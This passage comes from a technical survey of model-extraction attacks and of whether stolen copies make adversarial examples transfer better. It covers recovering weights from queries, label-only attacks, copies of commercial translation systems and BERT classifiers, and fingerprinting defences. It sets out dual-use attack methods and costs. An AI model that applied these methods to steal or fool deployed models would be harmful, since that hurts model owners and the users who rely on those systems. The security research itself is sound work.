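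Recovering those signatures was the harder part. Foerster and colleagues combined the two methods and extracted an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 units, they had found 6 of the 16 signatures in the fourth layer after 36 hours, and none in the eighth. Networks trained on random data, which earlier work had used for testing, were much easier to extract than those trained on digits. Many units in a digit classifier are rarely active, so the attacker struggles to find inputs that reveal their weights.

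Their work also shows how much a few wrong signs can harm a copy. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 units, reversing one sign in the second layer reduced test accuracy to about 95% relative to the original. With five wrong signs it was between 55% and 68%, and with 28 it was 27%. A single wrong sign also made it impossible to recover the next layer's signatures. Foerster and colleagues therefore tried every combination of the few signs they were unsure of and kept the one that allowed the next layer's extraction to succeed.

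Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, identified two reasons why signature recovery failed in deeper layers. The attacker's equations may not determine the weights because too many earlier units are inactive at a critical point, and the attacker may mistake a unit in a later layer for one in the layer being attacked. After addressing both problems, they extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within 0.036% of the target's on 73% of the input space. The error was larger on the rest, so the copy was not strictly functionally equivalent. The attacker needed the full raw output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic, and had to know the number and size of the layers.

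*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the attacker know the architecture. The attacker guesses the width of a layer, starting from one unit, and continues the attack to check the guess. If the guess is 12 units and the layer has 10, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly two zeros. The paper reports complete attacks on a range of deep ReLU networks, but these attacks also need raw outputs. Hiding the architecture would therefore give an owner little protection against an attacker who can see those outputs.

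### Using only the labels

Most services don't return raw outputs, and some return only a label. An attacker can then use the bends in the target's decision boundary. The boundary between two classes is flat as long as no unit switches, because the network is linear there, and it bends where it meets a critical point.

The attacker starts with two inputs that get different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until he reaches the boundary. He measures the direction perpendicular to the boundary there, follows the boundary until it bends, and measures the perpendicular again. For a unit in the first layer, the two perpendiculars differ by a multiple of the unit's weight vector. Labels reveal the directions of the perpendiculars but not their lengths, so from one bend he learns only that the weight vector lies in the plane containing both. He gets a second plane from a bend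 that the same unit causes elsewhere. The weight vector lies along the line where the two planes meet, which gives him the signature.

The first hard-label attack of this kind, published in 2024, needed exponential time to recover the signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024; Eurocrypt 2025) reduced this to polynomial time and recovered every sign in its experiment correctly, but the experiment took the bends and perpendiculars as given. According to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), its tests on trained networks also used the target's internal state, which a real attacker can't read. A later version of the polynomial-time paper includes a complete attack that uses only labels, but it was run against an artificial network with three hidden layers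 of 32 units and weights constructed to make the signs easy to find.

Ito and colleagues present what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained networks with several hidden layers. Their method for finding the signs needs no extra queries. It uses the angle between a unit's weights and the perpendicular to the boundary. This angle varies more from bend to bend on the side where the unit is active, because there the weights contribute to the boundary's direction. In an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 units, the method recovered 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers from 50 bends per unit, while the 2024 method recovered 337 from the same bends. Both again started from correct signatures. *Normal Alignment*, a paper from the same month, also infers signs from the perpendiculars and avoids trying every combination.

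The complete attack worked on smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise.

| Target | Queries | Agreement on noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four hidden layers | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| MNIST, six hidden layers | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four hidden layers | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST, six hidden layers | 106 billion | 99.744% |

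These figures are far above the 60% that trained Fashion-MNIST surrogates reached on noise, although those experiments used uniform noise and different networks. The figures here don't measure how often the copies repeat the targets' mistakes on digits or clothes. The attack recovered all 64 hidden units in the network with the lowest figure, so small errors in the weights are a more likely cause than missing units. In the networks with six hidden layers, the attack missed up to three units that were active on at most 1% of noise inputs, and such units could be active more often on real images. Ito and colleagues didn't test whether adversarial examples transfer.

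The attack used nearly 400,000 queries for each of the roughly 13,500 parameters in a four-layer target. The 2019 attack on a network with one hidden layer needed about 12 queries per parameter with access to the logits. At Google's 2016 minimum price, copying a four-layer target would cost about $2.7 million, and copying a six-layer target about $53 million.

Many services would be out of reach however much an attacker could spend, because all of these attacks send arbitrary real-valued inputs and measure tiny changes, while an ordinary image file allows only 256 values per colour. The attacks also target fully connected ReLU networks. The CIFAR-10 classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues attacked were convolutional and far larger, and none of these attacks has yet recovered such a network from its answers. The attacks have improved quickly, though, and researchers have begun to design defences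 specifically against them. One defence, TraintoDefend, alters how similar a network's weights are to confuse an attacker who groups measurements by unit, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) already describes an attack on it.

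## Whether higher agreement brings more transfer

The copies made by calculating a target's weights agreed with it almost everywhere, and every attack transferred. A trained surrogate rarely agrees so closely. It may match the target on 75% or 95% of natural images, and the attacker wants to know whether a few more percentage points would improve transfer enough to justify the extra queries. Many experiments on image classifiers bear on this question, but most change several things at once, and attacks also transfer between models that are not copies of each other.

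### How well attacks transfer without copying

Anyone with suitable training data can train a classifier on true labels without querying the target. Adversarial examples made on this independent model will fool the target at some rate, and the gain from copying is only how much more often examples made on the copy fool it.

The broadest measurements come from Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They gathered 181 image classifiers, used 18 as surrogates for nine attacks, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the rest. Their 12 ordinary CIFAR-10 targets misclassified 5.98% of unmodified test images. AutoAttack, a standard attack, raised this to 96.57% using ordinary surrogates and changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. If the attack never corrects a mistake, it fooled the targets on about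 96% of the images they would otherwise have got right. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the error rate rose from 24.22% to between 25.86% and 71.09%, depending on the attack. Under the same assumption, the best attack fooled the targets on about 62% of the images they would otherwise have got right.

A copy that attacked those CIFAR-10 targets in the same way could therefore beat the independent surrogates by at most four points. Xiao and colleagues' most faithful surrogate had a transfer rate of 99.72% with changes of almost the same size. They used a weaker attack on a different target, so one can't subtract one figure from the other. Without a control, though, nobody knows how much of the 99.72% came from copying.

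Independent surrogates do much worse with less data. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy et al., 2021) trained a ResNet-18 on the true labels of 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, about 8% of the training set. PGD examples made on it, again with changes of up to about 8/255, reduced a target's accuracy from 93.16% to 62.58%, so they fooled it on about a third of the images it had classified correctly. The baseline transfer rate on one dataset can therefore range from about a third to nearly 100%, depending on the attack and the surrogate's training. For this reason, the control suggested earlier, trained on the thief's own images with true labels, would also need the same architecture, training settings and attack as the stolen copy. Few papers on model stealing include such a control.

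### Comparing query strategies

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measured both agreement and transfer for several ways of choosing queries. The target models classified MNIST digits and German traffic signs, with average accuracies of 98% and 95%. The attacker started with ten natural images per class and made about 100,000 synthetic queries.

The study measured agreement in two ways. Test agreement compares the two models' labels on held-out photographs or digits, averaged over the classes so that rare traffic signs count as much as common ones. Random agreement compares their labels on 4,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the input space. The adversarial examples changed the attacker's starting images by up to 64/255 per pixel, a quarter of the full range. Random changes of that size fooled the MNIST target 7.5% of the time.

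The table compares five query strategies, all using the same training procedure and hard labels. The first four perturb an image with FGSM steps on the current surrogate, either away from the image's present class or towards another class chosen at random. The last randomly shifts an image's brightness or colours.

| Query strategy | Digits: test agreement | Digits: targeted transfer | Signs: test agreement | Signs: targeted transfer |
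|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step away from the class | 96.0% | 28.3% | 39.6% | 59.3% |
| Several small steps away | 95.9% | 27.7% | 45.2% | 51.8% |
| One step towards a random class | 96.8% | 32.9% | 26.1% | 59.5% |
| Several small steps towards it | 96.7% | 32.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Random brightness or colour shifts | 88.9% | 6.4% | 63.9% | 9.5% |

On digits, the strategies with higher test agreement also have higher targeted transfer. On traffic signs, the surrogate with the highest test agreement is by far the worst for targeted attacks. Across the five sign surrogates, the correlation between test agreement and targeted transfer is about $-0.6$, but without the colour shifts it is about 0.4, so five points are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

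The colour shifts probably helped with natural images because traffic sign photographs differ a lot in contrast, as Juuti and colleagues suggest. But shifting a whole colour channel by the same amount reveals little about how the target responds when an attacker changes each pixel separately. The FGSM queries are small steps of the kind an attack takes. This fits the earlier argument that agreement has to hold on inputs like those the attacker will send.

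On traffic signs, untargeted transfer did not vary with either measure of agreement because it was nearly always close to 100%. A surrogate trained on just five natural images per class, with hard labels, agreed with the target on about 18% of the test set, yet 91% of its untargeted examples transferred. An untargeted attack is easy when the changes to the image are large and any of 42 wrong answers counts as success, so a high transfer rate here is poor evidence that the surrogate copied the target. On digits, where transfer was not always near 100%, replacing FGSM steps with brightness shifts lowered test agreement by 7 points and untargeted transfer by 50.

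Random agreement was the least useful measure for predicting transfer. Juuti and colleagues tested the query method of Tramèr and colleagues, which starts with random points and then searches between them for the surrogate's decision boundary. It had the highest random agreement of the attacks they compared on digits, but its test agreement was 6.3% and its targeted transfer 1.1%. For the attacks that started from natural images, random agreement stopped rising after six rounds, but in the best of these attacks, transfer began to rise steeply only after the seventh round.

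Better training had a similar effect. Juuti and colleagues kept the query rule of Papernot and colleagues, but chose the learning rate and training time by cross-validation and added dropout. Compared with the original settings, a digit surrogate's test agreement rose only from 95.1% to 96.0%, while targeted transfer rose from 10.6% to 28.3% and untargeted transfer from 56.2% to 77.0%. Juuti and colleagues attribute the steep rise in the late rounds to dropout, which may have kept the surrogate from overfitting its synthetic queries.

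Soft labels allow a cleaner test, because the attacker can send the same images and change only the form of the answers. With 50 natural images per class and no synthetic ones, receiving probabilities instead of only the top label raised targeted transfer from 16% to 20% on digits and from 25% to 35% on signs. Untargeted transfer on digits rose from 48% to 65%. Test agreement improved by at most three points. The surrogate must have learned something from the probabilities that hardly shows in its top labels on test images, most likely how the target's confidence changes near those images.

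The surrogate's architecture also affects the two measures differently. Juuti and colleagues built five MNIST networks with one to five layers and tried every pairing of target and surrogate. A surrogate at least as complex as the target nearly always had good test agreement. Matching the target's architecture was better for transfer, and 19 of the 20 mismatches reduced the untargeted transfer rate. Against the one-layer target, the rate fell from 99.4% with a one-layer surrogate to about 53% with a four-layer one.

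### Leaking more of the target's weights

Giving the attacker part of the target's weights is a more direct way to vary how closely a copy matches the target. Rakin and colleagues did this with a hardware attack. The attacker runs a program on the same machine as the target and repeatedly accesses rows of memory until electrical interference flips bits in a neighbouring row. Whether a bit flips depends on the values stored next to it, so the attacker can infer bits of the target's weights from flips in his own memory, without seeing the target's answers to any input.

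The target stores each weight in eight bits. The attacker concentrates on leaking the most significant bit, because knowing it halves the range in which the weight can lie. He knows the architecture and trains a surrogate on the same 4,096 labelled images as the independent model above, with a penalty that pulls each partly known weight towards the middle of its remaining range. The independent model is a proper control because the surrogate differs from it only in using the leaked bits.

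The table gives results for surrogates that used only the most significant bits. Accuracy under attack is the target's accuracy on adversarial examples made using the surrogate, so lower accuracy means more transfer.

| Rounds of leakage | ResNet-18: fidelity | ResNet-18: accuracy under attack | VGG-11: fidelity | VGG-11: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.59% | 62.58% | 71.52% | 62.08% |
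| 1,500 | 78.24% | 54.80% | 74.04% | 58.27% |
| 3,000 | 86.97% | 12.49% | 78.48% | 37.60% |
| 4,000 | 90.60% | 2.21% | 80.42% | 26.44% |
| Full access to the target | 100% | 0% | 100% | 4.63% |

More leakage increased both fidelity and transfer at every step, but transfer did not rise in proportion to fidelity. On the ResNet-18, the target's accuracy under attack fell by about 8 points when fidelity rose by the first 4.7 points, and by another 42 points when fidelity rose by the next 8.7. After 4,000 rounds, the attacker had about 90% of the most significant bits, and the attacks worked almost as well as with full access, although the models still disagreed on more than 9% of test images.

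A surrogate with higher fidelity doesn't always produce adversarial examples that transfer better. For a ResNet-34 target, the attacker reached 88.20% fidelity after 3,000 rounds with the most significant bits alone and 86.08% with all the leaked bits. Adversarial examples from the less faithful surrogate were slightly more effective, reducing the target's accuracy to 5.28% instead of 7.61%. The same reversal occurred after 4,000 rounds.

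Rakin and colleagues varied the leaked information themselves, so their experiment shows that the leaks caused the extra transfer, but not that agreement on test images was the reason. The leaks also raised the ResNet-18 surrogate's own accuracy from 72.68% to above 88%, and the results of Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a well-trained independent model can do nearly as much damage. The published accuracies and fidelities also don't show whether the surrogate learned to repeat the target's mistakes, because error agreement could be anywhere from 13% to 57% without leaks, and from 22% to 61% after 4,000 rounds with all the leaked bits.

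The traffic sign results are more helpful because the independent surrogate was already 98.67% accurate. The leaks raised its accuracy only to 99.57% and its fidelity from 98.01% to 98.77%, yet the target's accuracy under attack fell from 68.28% to 43.50%. Better performance on the task can hardly explain a drop of 25 points. More likely, the leaks brought the surrogate's weights closer to the target's, so the two models responded more similarly to small input changes. Fidelity on ordinary signs was already too high to show this improvement.

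### Weaknesses that only copies share

If copying passes on specific mistakes, there should be adversarial examples that fool a target and its copies but not independent models. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, set out to find some, so that an owner could recognise a stolen model by its answers. They call such examples conferrable. For a wrong label $t$, a set $S$ of copies and a set $R$ of independent models, which they call reference models, an input's score is

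$$\text{Confer}(x;t)=\Pr_{m\in S}[m(x)=t]\,\Big(1-\Pr_{m\in R}[m(x)=t]\Big).$$

The score is 1 if every copy outputs $t$ and no reference model does. An ordinary transferable example, which makes every model output $t$, scores 0.

The owner trains 18 copies and 18 reference models, all ResNet-20, on his own CIFAR-10 training data. The copies learn from his model's labels, and the reference models learn from the true labels. He then searches for small changes to an image that raise the score, and keeps only examples that score at least 0.95. An example passes only if all 18 copies give the wrong label $t$ and none of the reference models does, because a single exception lowers the score to $17/18$, or 0.944.

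To test a suspect model, the owner sends it these examples and counts how often it gives the expected wrong answers. Lukas and colleagues report that the count separated retrained copies from reference models perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen reference model, so guessing gives 0.5. An earlier method used adversarial examples close to the target's boundary without selecting them for this property, and its AUC was 0.63. The fingerprint also remained detectable in copies extracted with other architectures and in copies made by several published stealing attacks.

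This is the best evidence in the literature on image classifiers that copying itself passes on weaknesses. The copies and the owner's reference models differ only in their training labels, so a shared architecture or dataset can't explain why only the copies give the wrong answer. The 0.63 suggests that ordinary adversarial examples near the boundary only weakly separate copies from reference models, which agrees with the modest effect of distillation that Ojha and colleagues measured.

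Conferrable examples are rare by construction, however. The owner searches for them with full access to the original and 36 other models, so they don't show how often an average attack benefits from copying. They also transfer from the original to the copy, whereas a thief needs examples that transfer from the copy to the original.

A copy can lose these weaknesses and remain accurate. The fingerprint failed when the thief trained his copy adversarially from scratch. It also failed when he started from a network pretrained on a small-image version of ImageNet and queried the target with CIFAR-10 images. The second failure resembles the CIFAR-10 results of Oliynyk and colleagues, in which a pretrained surrogate repeated only a fifth of the mistakes of a target trained from scratch.

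### Similarity between models that nobody copied

Other researchers have looked for a relation between similarity and transfer among existing models. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, took transfer itself as the measure of similarity. For models $A$ and $B$, they keep the images that both classify correctly, craft examples on each model, and find how often these fool the other. If the two rates are $T_{A\to B}$ and $T_{B\to A}$, in per cent, the similarity is

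$$\text{SAT}(A,B)=\log\frac{T_{A\to B}+T_{B\to A}}{2},$$

with a small floor to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. They applied it to 69 ImageNet classifiers using 50 steps of PGD with changes of up to 8/255.

All 69 models had accuracies between 79% and 83%, so differences in accuracy explain little of the variation. The basic type of architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, mattered most. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as components such as the activation function. An attacker choosing among equally accurate independent surrogates would therefore benefit from picking one with the same type of architecture as the target.

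The study can't show that adversarial examples transfer better between similar models, because it defines similarity by transfer. Hwang and colleagues justify this definition by citing earlier work that connects transfer to gradients and decision boundaries. Their similarity score also averages transfer in both directions. If 80% of examples transfer from $A$ to $B$ and 20% from $B$ to $A$, the score is the same as for 50% each way, but only the 80% matters to a thief who holds $A$ and attacks $B$.

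*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites earlier work in which attacks on similar architectures produced similar perturbations, but notes that researchers still need consistent and fair ways to compare transferability. Even a strong correlation between similarity and transfer among existing models would not establish the cause. Models of the same family have similar architectures, training recipes and features, and any of these could raise both similarity and transfer. An attacker who queries a target changes the labels his surrogate learns from, but usually not its architecture, training recipe or features.

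### More transfer at the same agreement

Changing only the attack can change the transfer rate, even though the models, and so their agreement on natural images, stay the same. Fenaux and colleagues ran eight attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 surrogate, and the resulting examples produced error rates from 7.66% to 32.78% on ordinary targets. Juuti and colleagues crafted examples on surrogates trained by the original method of Papernot and colleagues. A single FGSM step fooled the digit target 24.4% of the time, and dividing the same change into 11 smaller steps raised this to 57.4%. Adding momentum, which averages gradients over successive steps, reduced untargeted transfer to 40.6% but raised targeted transfer from 12.2% to 17.0%.

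Crafting examples on several surrogates together also helps. Lukas and colleagues cite two studies that found this, by Liu and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues, and their own search relies on it. The gradient account suggests why. Suppose that each of $K$ surrogates has a gradient of length one, with an alignment of $R$ with the target's gradient and $\rho$ with each other's. The average of their gradients then has an alignment with the target's of

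$$R\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}.$$

With $R=\rho=0.25$, averaging the gradients of four surrogates raises the alignment from 0.25 to 0.38, and averaging a very large number would raise it to about 0.5. Each surrogate is no more like the target than before, but averaging cancels the parts of their gradients that they don't share, and the shared parts are more likely to affect another model. If the surrogates closely resemble each other, with $\rho=0.9$, using four instead of one improves the alignment by only 4%. A thief who trains four nearly identical copies may therefore gain less than someone who combines four different architectures, unless each copy is much closer to the target to begin with.

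Smoother surrogates can also improve transfer, even though they may copy fewer of the target's unusual mistakes. The strongly regularised surrogates that Demontis and colleagues tested often did this, and the effect of dropout in *PRADA* may be another example.

### Do robust surrogates transfer better?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 targets and found that those defended by adversarial training or other methods averaged 87.72% accuracy, compared with 94.02% for ordinary ones. A robust surrogate is therefore likely to agree less with an ordinary target on natural images than an ordinary surrogate would. If its adversarial examples still transferred better, something other than that agreement would have to be responsible.

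*Defense That Attacks* reports that higher agreement brings more transfer, and Fenaux and colleagues report the opposite. The table shows the average error rates of the ImageNet targets in both papers. The right-hand column is for the second most robust of the three surrogates that Fenaux and colleagues tried.

| Surrogate | Target | *Defense That Attacks*, changes up to 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, changes up to 4/255 |
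|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 67.12% | 57.43% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 73.42% | 32.38% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 51.91% | 30.04% |
| Robust | Robust | 86.84% | 32.56% |

In both papers, robust surrogates work better than ordinary ones against robust targets, though by very different amounts. But against ordinary targets, robust surrogates produced an error rate 6 points higher than ordinary surrogates in one study and 25 points lower in the other. Fenaux and colleagues found an even larger gap on CIFAR-10, where the mean error rate was 77.41% with ordinary surrogates and at most 28.21% with robust ones.

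Part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted errors. *Defense That Attacks* gives accuracy under attack without subtracting the mistakes that targets make on unmodified images. Its adversarially trained models were only 50% to 72% accurate on those images, so the figures for ordinary and robust targets are not comparable. But this doesn't affect the disputed comparison, because the two surrogates attacked the same ordinary targets. In the study by Fenaux and colleagues, ordinary targets misclassified 24.22% of unmodified images, so the robust surrogate added only about 8 points to the error rate.

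The size of the changes is a more likely explanation. A robust surrogate resists small changes by design. If an attacker can't fool his own surrogate within 4/255, the image probably won't fool the target either, and Fenaux and colleagues included such failures in their count. At 16/255 the attacker can fool the surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* suggests that to do so he must alter features that many models use, such as the shape of an animal's head or body, whereas attacks on ordinary models tend to alter textures that fewer models share.

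The robust models also differed. *Defense That Attacks* trained its surrogates against changes of only 2/255, using a form of adversarial training that needs less compute. Under PGD with changes of 4/255, the four surrogates had 7% to 14% accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues took theirs from a benchmark of published defences that tests ImageNet models at 4/255. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* found that a little robustness improves a surrogate and too much makes it worse, which could explain the papers' different results. However, even the least robust of the three ImageNet surrogates that Fenaux and colleagues used did poorly on ordinary targets, with a mean error rate of 29.58%.

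The ordinary surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* may also have been a weak baseline. They were small networks, such as MobileNetV2 and a tiny vision transformer. The paper used a single attack, which combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image. With four times the allowed change, this attack caused a 67.12% error rate in ordinary targets. The best attack from an ordinary surrogate in the other study reached 71.09%, though on a different set of models.

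The results conflict for ordinary targets, but the experiments test different claims. One concerns large changes and slightly robust surrogates, and the other small changes and published defences. Running both groups of surrogates against the same targets at 4/255 and 16/255 would show which difference matters.

Fenaux and colleagues tested one attack, LGV, that comes close to an intervention on robustness. It continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate before crafting examples. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV caused an error rate of 95.48% in ordinary targets, while none of the other eight attacks exceeded 32.78%. The researchers suspect that the extra training removes the surrogate's robustness, but they didn't check this directly, and LGV may help in other ways. If they are right, a poor surrogate can become an excellent one without any queries to the target.

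### Copying a robust target

A target's owner may also use adversarial training, which changes what a thief can copy. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) compared how well ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers can be extracted. For a target that classified images of house numbers, the thief sent it downsized ImageNet photographs and trained a surrogate with a different architecture on the probabilities it returned.

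| Target | Fidelity, 15,000 queries | Fidelity, 25,000 queries | Fidelity, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.50% | 72.01% | 84.84% |
| Trained on FGSM examples | 63.35% | 78.74% | 86.97% |
| Trained on PGD examples | 65.83% | 76.76% | 86.28% |

The robust targets in the table were trained with changes of 0.10 per colour value. They were easier to copy than the ordinary target, but the difference shrank from as much as 8.3 points with few queries to about 2 points with more. At 50,000 queries, a target trained on FGSM examples with changes of 0.15 was slightly harder to copy than the ordinary one.

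Khaled and colleagues also found that copies of robust targets resisted adversarial examples better than copies of ordinary targets did. In explaining the result, they describe the test examples as crafted to fool the target, not the copy. A copy can withstand such examples because they transfer badly, even if an attacker who worked on the copy directly could fool it easily. The result therefore need not contradict the finding that students often fail to inherit a teacher's robustness from its outputs alone.

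Higher fidelity to a robust target does not necessarily make the target easier to attack, because it resists small changes from any source. Khaled and colleagues do not report how often adversarial examples made on their copies fooled the targets. Fenaux and colleagues provide a baseline: their best attack from an independent robust surrogate raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 targets from 12.28% to 29.47%, while the best from an ordinary surrogate raised it to only 16.89%. A thief who suspects that the target is robust could therefore train his copy adversarially too, using the target's labels in place of the true ones. His attack would need to raise the error rate above 29.47% to show that querying the target had helped.

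## Shared errors and stolen copies of language models

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so two classifiers either agree on an image or they don't. Some language models also do this, such as those that sort reviews into positive and negative. Fidelity and error agreement mean the same thing for these models as for image classifiers. A model that writes text doesn't pick from a fixed list, and two such models can give different answers that are both right.

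### Agreement between two texts

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) give a German sentence that a system could translate as "other places in the country had similar rooms" or as "other sites in the country had similar rooms". Exact matching would count these as a disagreement. Translation researchers use BLEU instead, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. Let $p_n$ be the share of the $n$-word sequences in one text that also occur in the other, and let $b$ be a penalty for texts that are too short. Then

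$$\text{BLEU}=100\,b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The two translations share 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 pairs, 4 of 6 triples and 3 of 5 runs of four words, which gives a BLEU score of 70.7. Changing "similar" to "different" instead would be a mistranslation but would give the same score. BLEU therefore measures how closely a copy's wording matches the target's, and is a poor guide to whether the copy repeats the target's mistakes.

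Another measure uses the copy's probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An attacker can feed the target's answer $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to a question $x$ into the copy $g$ and compute

$$-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log g(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A low value means the copy assigns high probability to the target's wording, even if it would generate different wording itself. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) calls next-token prediction a local notion of fidelity. The copy predicts each token from the target's earlier tokens, so a good score doesn't guarantee that it would reach the same answer if it generated the whole text itself.

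Researchers also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. According to *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), texts with very similar embeddings usually have similar meanings but can still differ in specific content, so this comparison may miss a mistake.

For these reasons, most work on shared errors uses questions with one correct answer, usually multiple choice. Even then, a language model may answer the same question differently each time, which complicates counting shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) asks each model every question five times and pairs each of one model's answers with each of the other's. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it measures the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. Even an exact copy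 can score below 100% on this measure. If a model gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half, its copy scores about a third.

### Translation systems copied in 2020

Wallace and colleagues first copied a German–English system that they had trained themselves. The target scored 34.6 BLEU against human translations, and a copy with the same architecture and source sentences scored 34.4. The copy scored 69.7 against the target's translations. Two networks trained on the same human translations with different random seeds scored 62.1 against each other, so learning from the target's output added less than eight points. A copy with a different architecture and different queries scored 63.2 against the target.

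The researchers then sent about 4.5 million English sentences to each of three commercial systems and trained a network on the German translations. They estimate that the data cost as little as $10.

| System | System's BLEU | Copy's BLEU | BLEU between system and copy | Word flips that transferred | Nonsense that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 65.6 | 22.0% | 17.5% |
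| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 67.7 | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 69.0 | 23.0% | 11.0% |

All three copies used the same network design and the same English sentences, yet the copy of Systran scored about four BLEU points below the copy of Google. If the copies had corrected their targets' mistakes, as some pretrained image surrogates did, the gap should have been smaller. The copy of Systran seems to have learned whatever lowered Systran's score, which may include correct but unusual wording, since that also lowers BLEU scores.

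The last two columns concern adversarial inputs. An attacker can't change a word by a fraction, as he can a pixel, so he replaces whole tokens. The network turns each token into an embedding, and replacing embedding $e_i$ with $e'$ changes the copy's loss by approximately

$$(e'-e_i)^\top\nabla_{e_i}L_g.$$

Wallace and colleagues used this formula to shortlist replacements, tried the best 50, and repeated the process. Word flips, which are meant to turn one word of the translation into its opposite, changed 10% to 13% of the input's tokens. The nonsense attack scrambles the input as much as it can while keeping the copy's translation the same, so gibberish could be translated as a threat. In one attack, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google translate the temperature as 22°C.

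At least 77% of the attempts fooled the copy, but at most 23% of those successes also fooled the original. Nonsense inputs transferred less often as the BLEU between system and copy rose, while the transfer of flips showed no consistent relation to BLEU. Three systems are too few to establish a trend, but the results don't support the idea that attacks transfer more often when the copy's wording is closer to the original's.

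Unlike most of the image studies, the study by Wallace and colleagues had controls. Attacks crafted on a network trained on human translations worked on Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those crafted on the copy. Nonsense inputs transferred from a copy to the researchers' own German–English target 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two networks trained on separate halves of the data. Wallace and colleagues call the 11.5% baseline very rough because those two networks had less data. Copying appears to have doubled or tripled the transfer rate, although most attacks still failed.

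### Text classifiers copied in 2021

*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly. The targets classified reviews by sentiment, or articles and blog posts by topic, and returned probabilities. The attacker's copy also started from the public BERT weights. To train it, the attacker sent reviews or news articles from another source to the target. The attacker then used the copy to find the words with the largest gradients and put typing errors in them.

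The table compares as many queries as the target had training texts (1×) with five times as many.

| Task | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, 1× | Copy's accuracy, 5× | Transfer, 1× | Transfer, 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 85.5% | 85.3% | 85.8% | 48.6% | 47.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 94.1% | 95.0% | 35.5% | 43.3% |
| News topics | 94.5% | 90.5% | 92.3% | 47.5% | 53.6% |
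| Blog topics | 97.1% | 88.2% | 92.8% | 64.9% | 76.5% |

On three of the four tasks, adversarial examples transferred more often when the copies were made with more queries. He et al. attribute this to higher fidelity, but they report only the copies' accuracy, so readers can't check this explanation. The copies for the blog task differed most from their target in accuracy but still had the highest transfer rates.

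The copy's architecture mattered more than its accuracy. Against a large BERT target trained on news, a large copy had a transfer rate of 59.3% and a smaller copy 42.7%, though their accuracies were similar, at 91.0% and 89.9%. Against the smaller target, the smaller copy had the higher transfer rate, 47.5% compared with 37.2% for the large copy. A copy of the same size as the target starts from the same public weights, which may explain some of its advantage.

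He and colleagues argue that the stolen copy makes the target more vulnerable, because their attack transferred more often than three attacks that don't use gradients, and in the best case more than twice as often. But the success of those three attacks changed with the number of queries used to train the copy, so those attacks seem to have used the copy too. If so, the comparison shows the benefit of using gradients rather than the benefit of stealing the model. Measuring the benefit of stealing would again require a control model trained on true labels, since a typo in a review's most important word might fool almost any classifier.

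### Language models that err alike

Today's language models share many mistakes even when nobody is known to have copied one from another. Goel and colleagues measured this with CAPA, their extension of error consistency. It replaces each model's single answer with its probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ for each option $o$, and takes the observed agreement over a set of questions $D$ as

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

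This is how often the two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If every question has $k$ options and the models give the correct one average probabilities of $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the agreement expected by chance is

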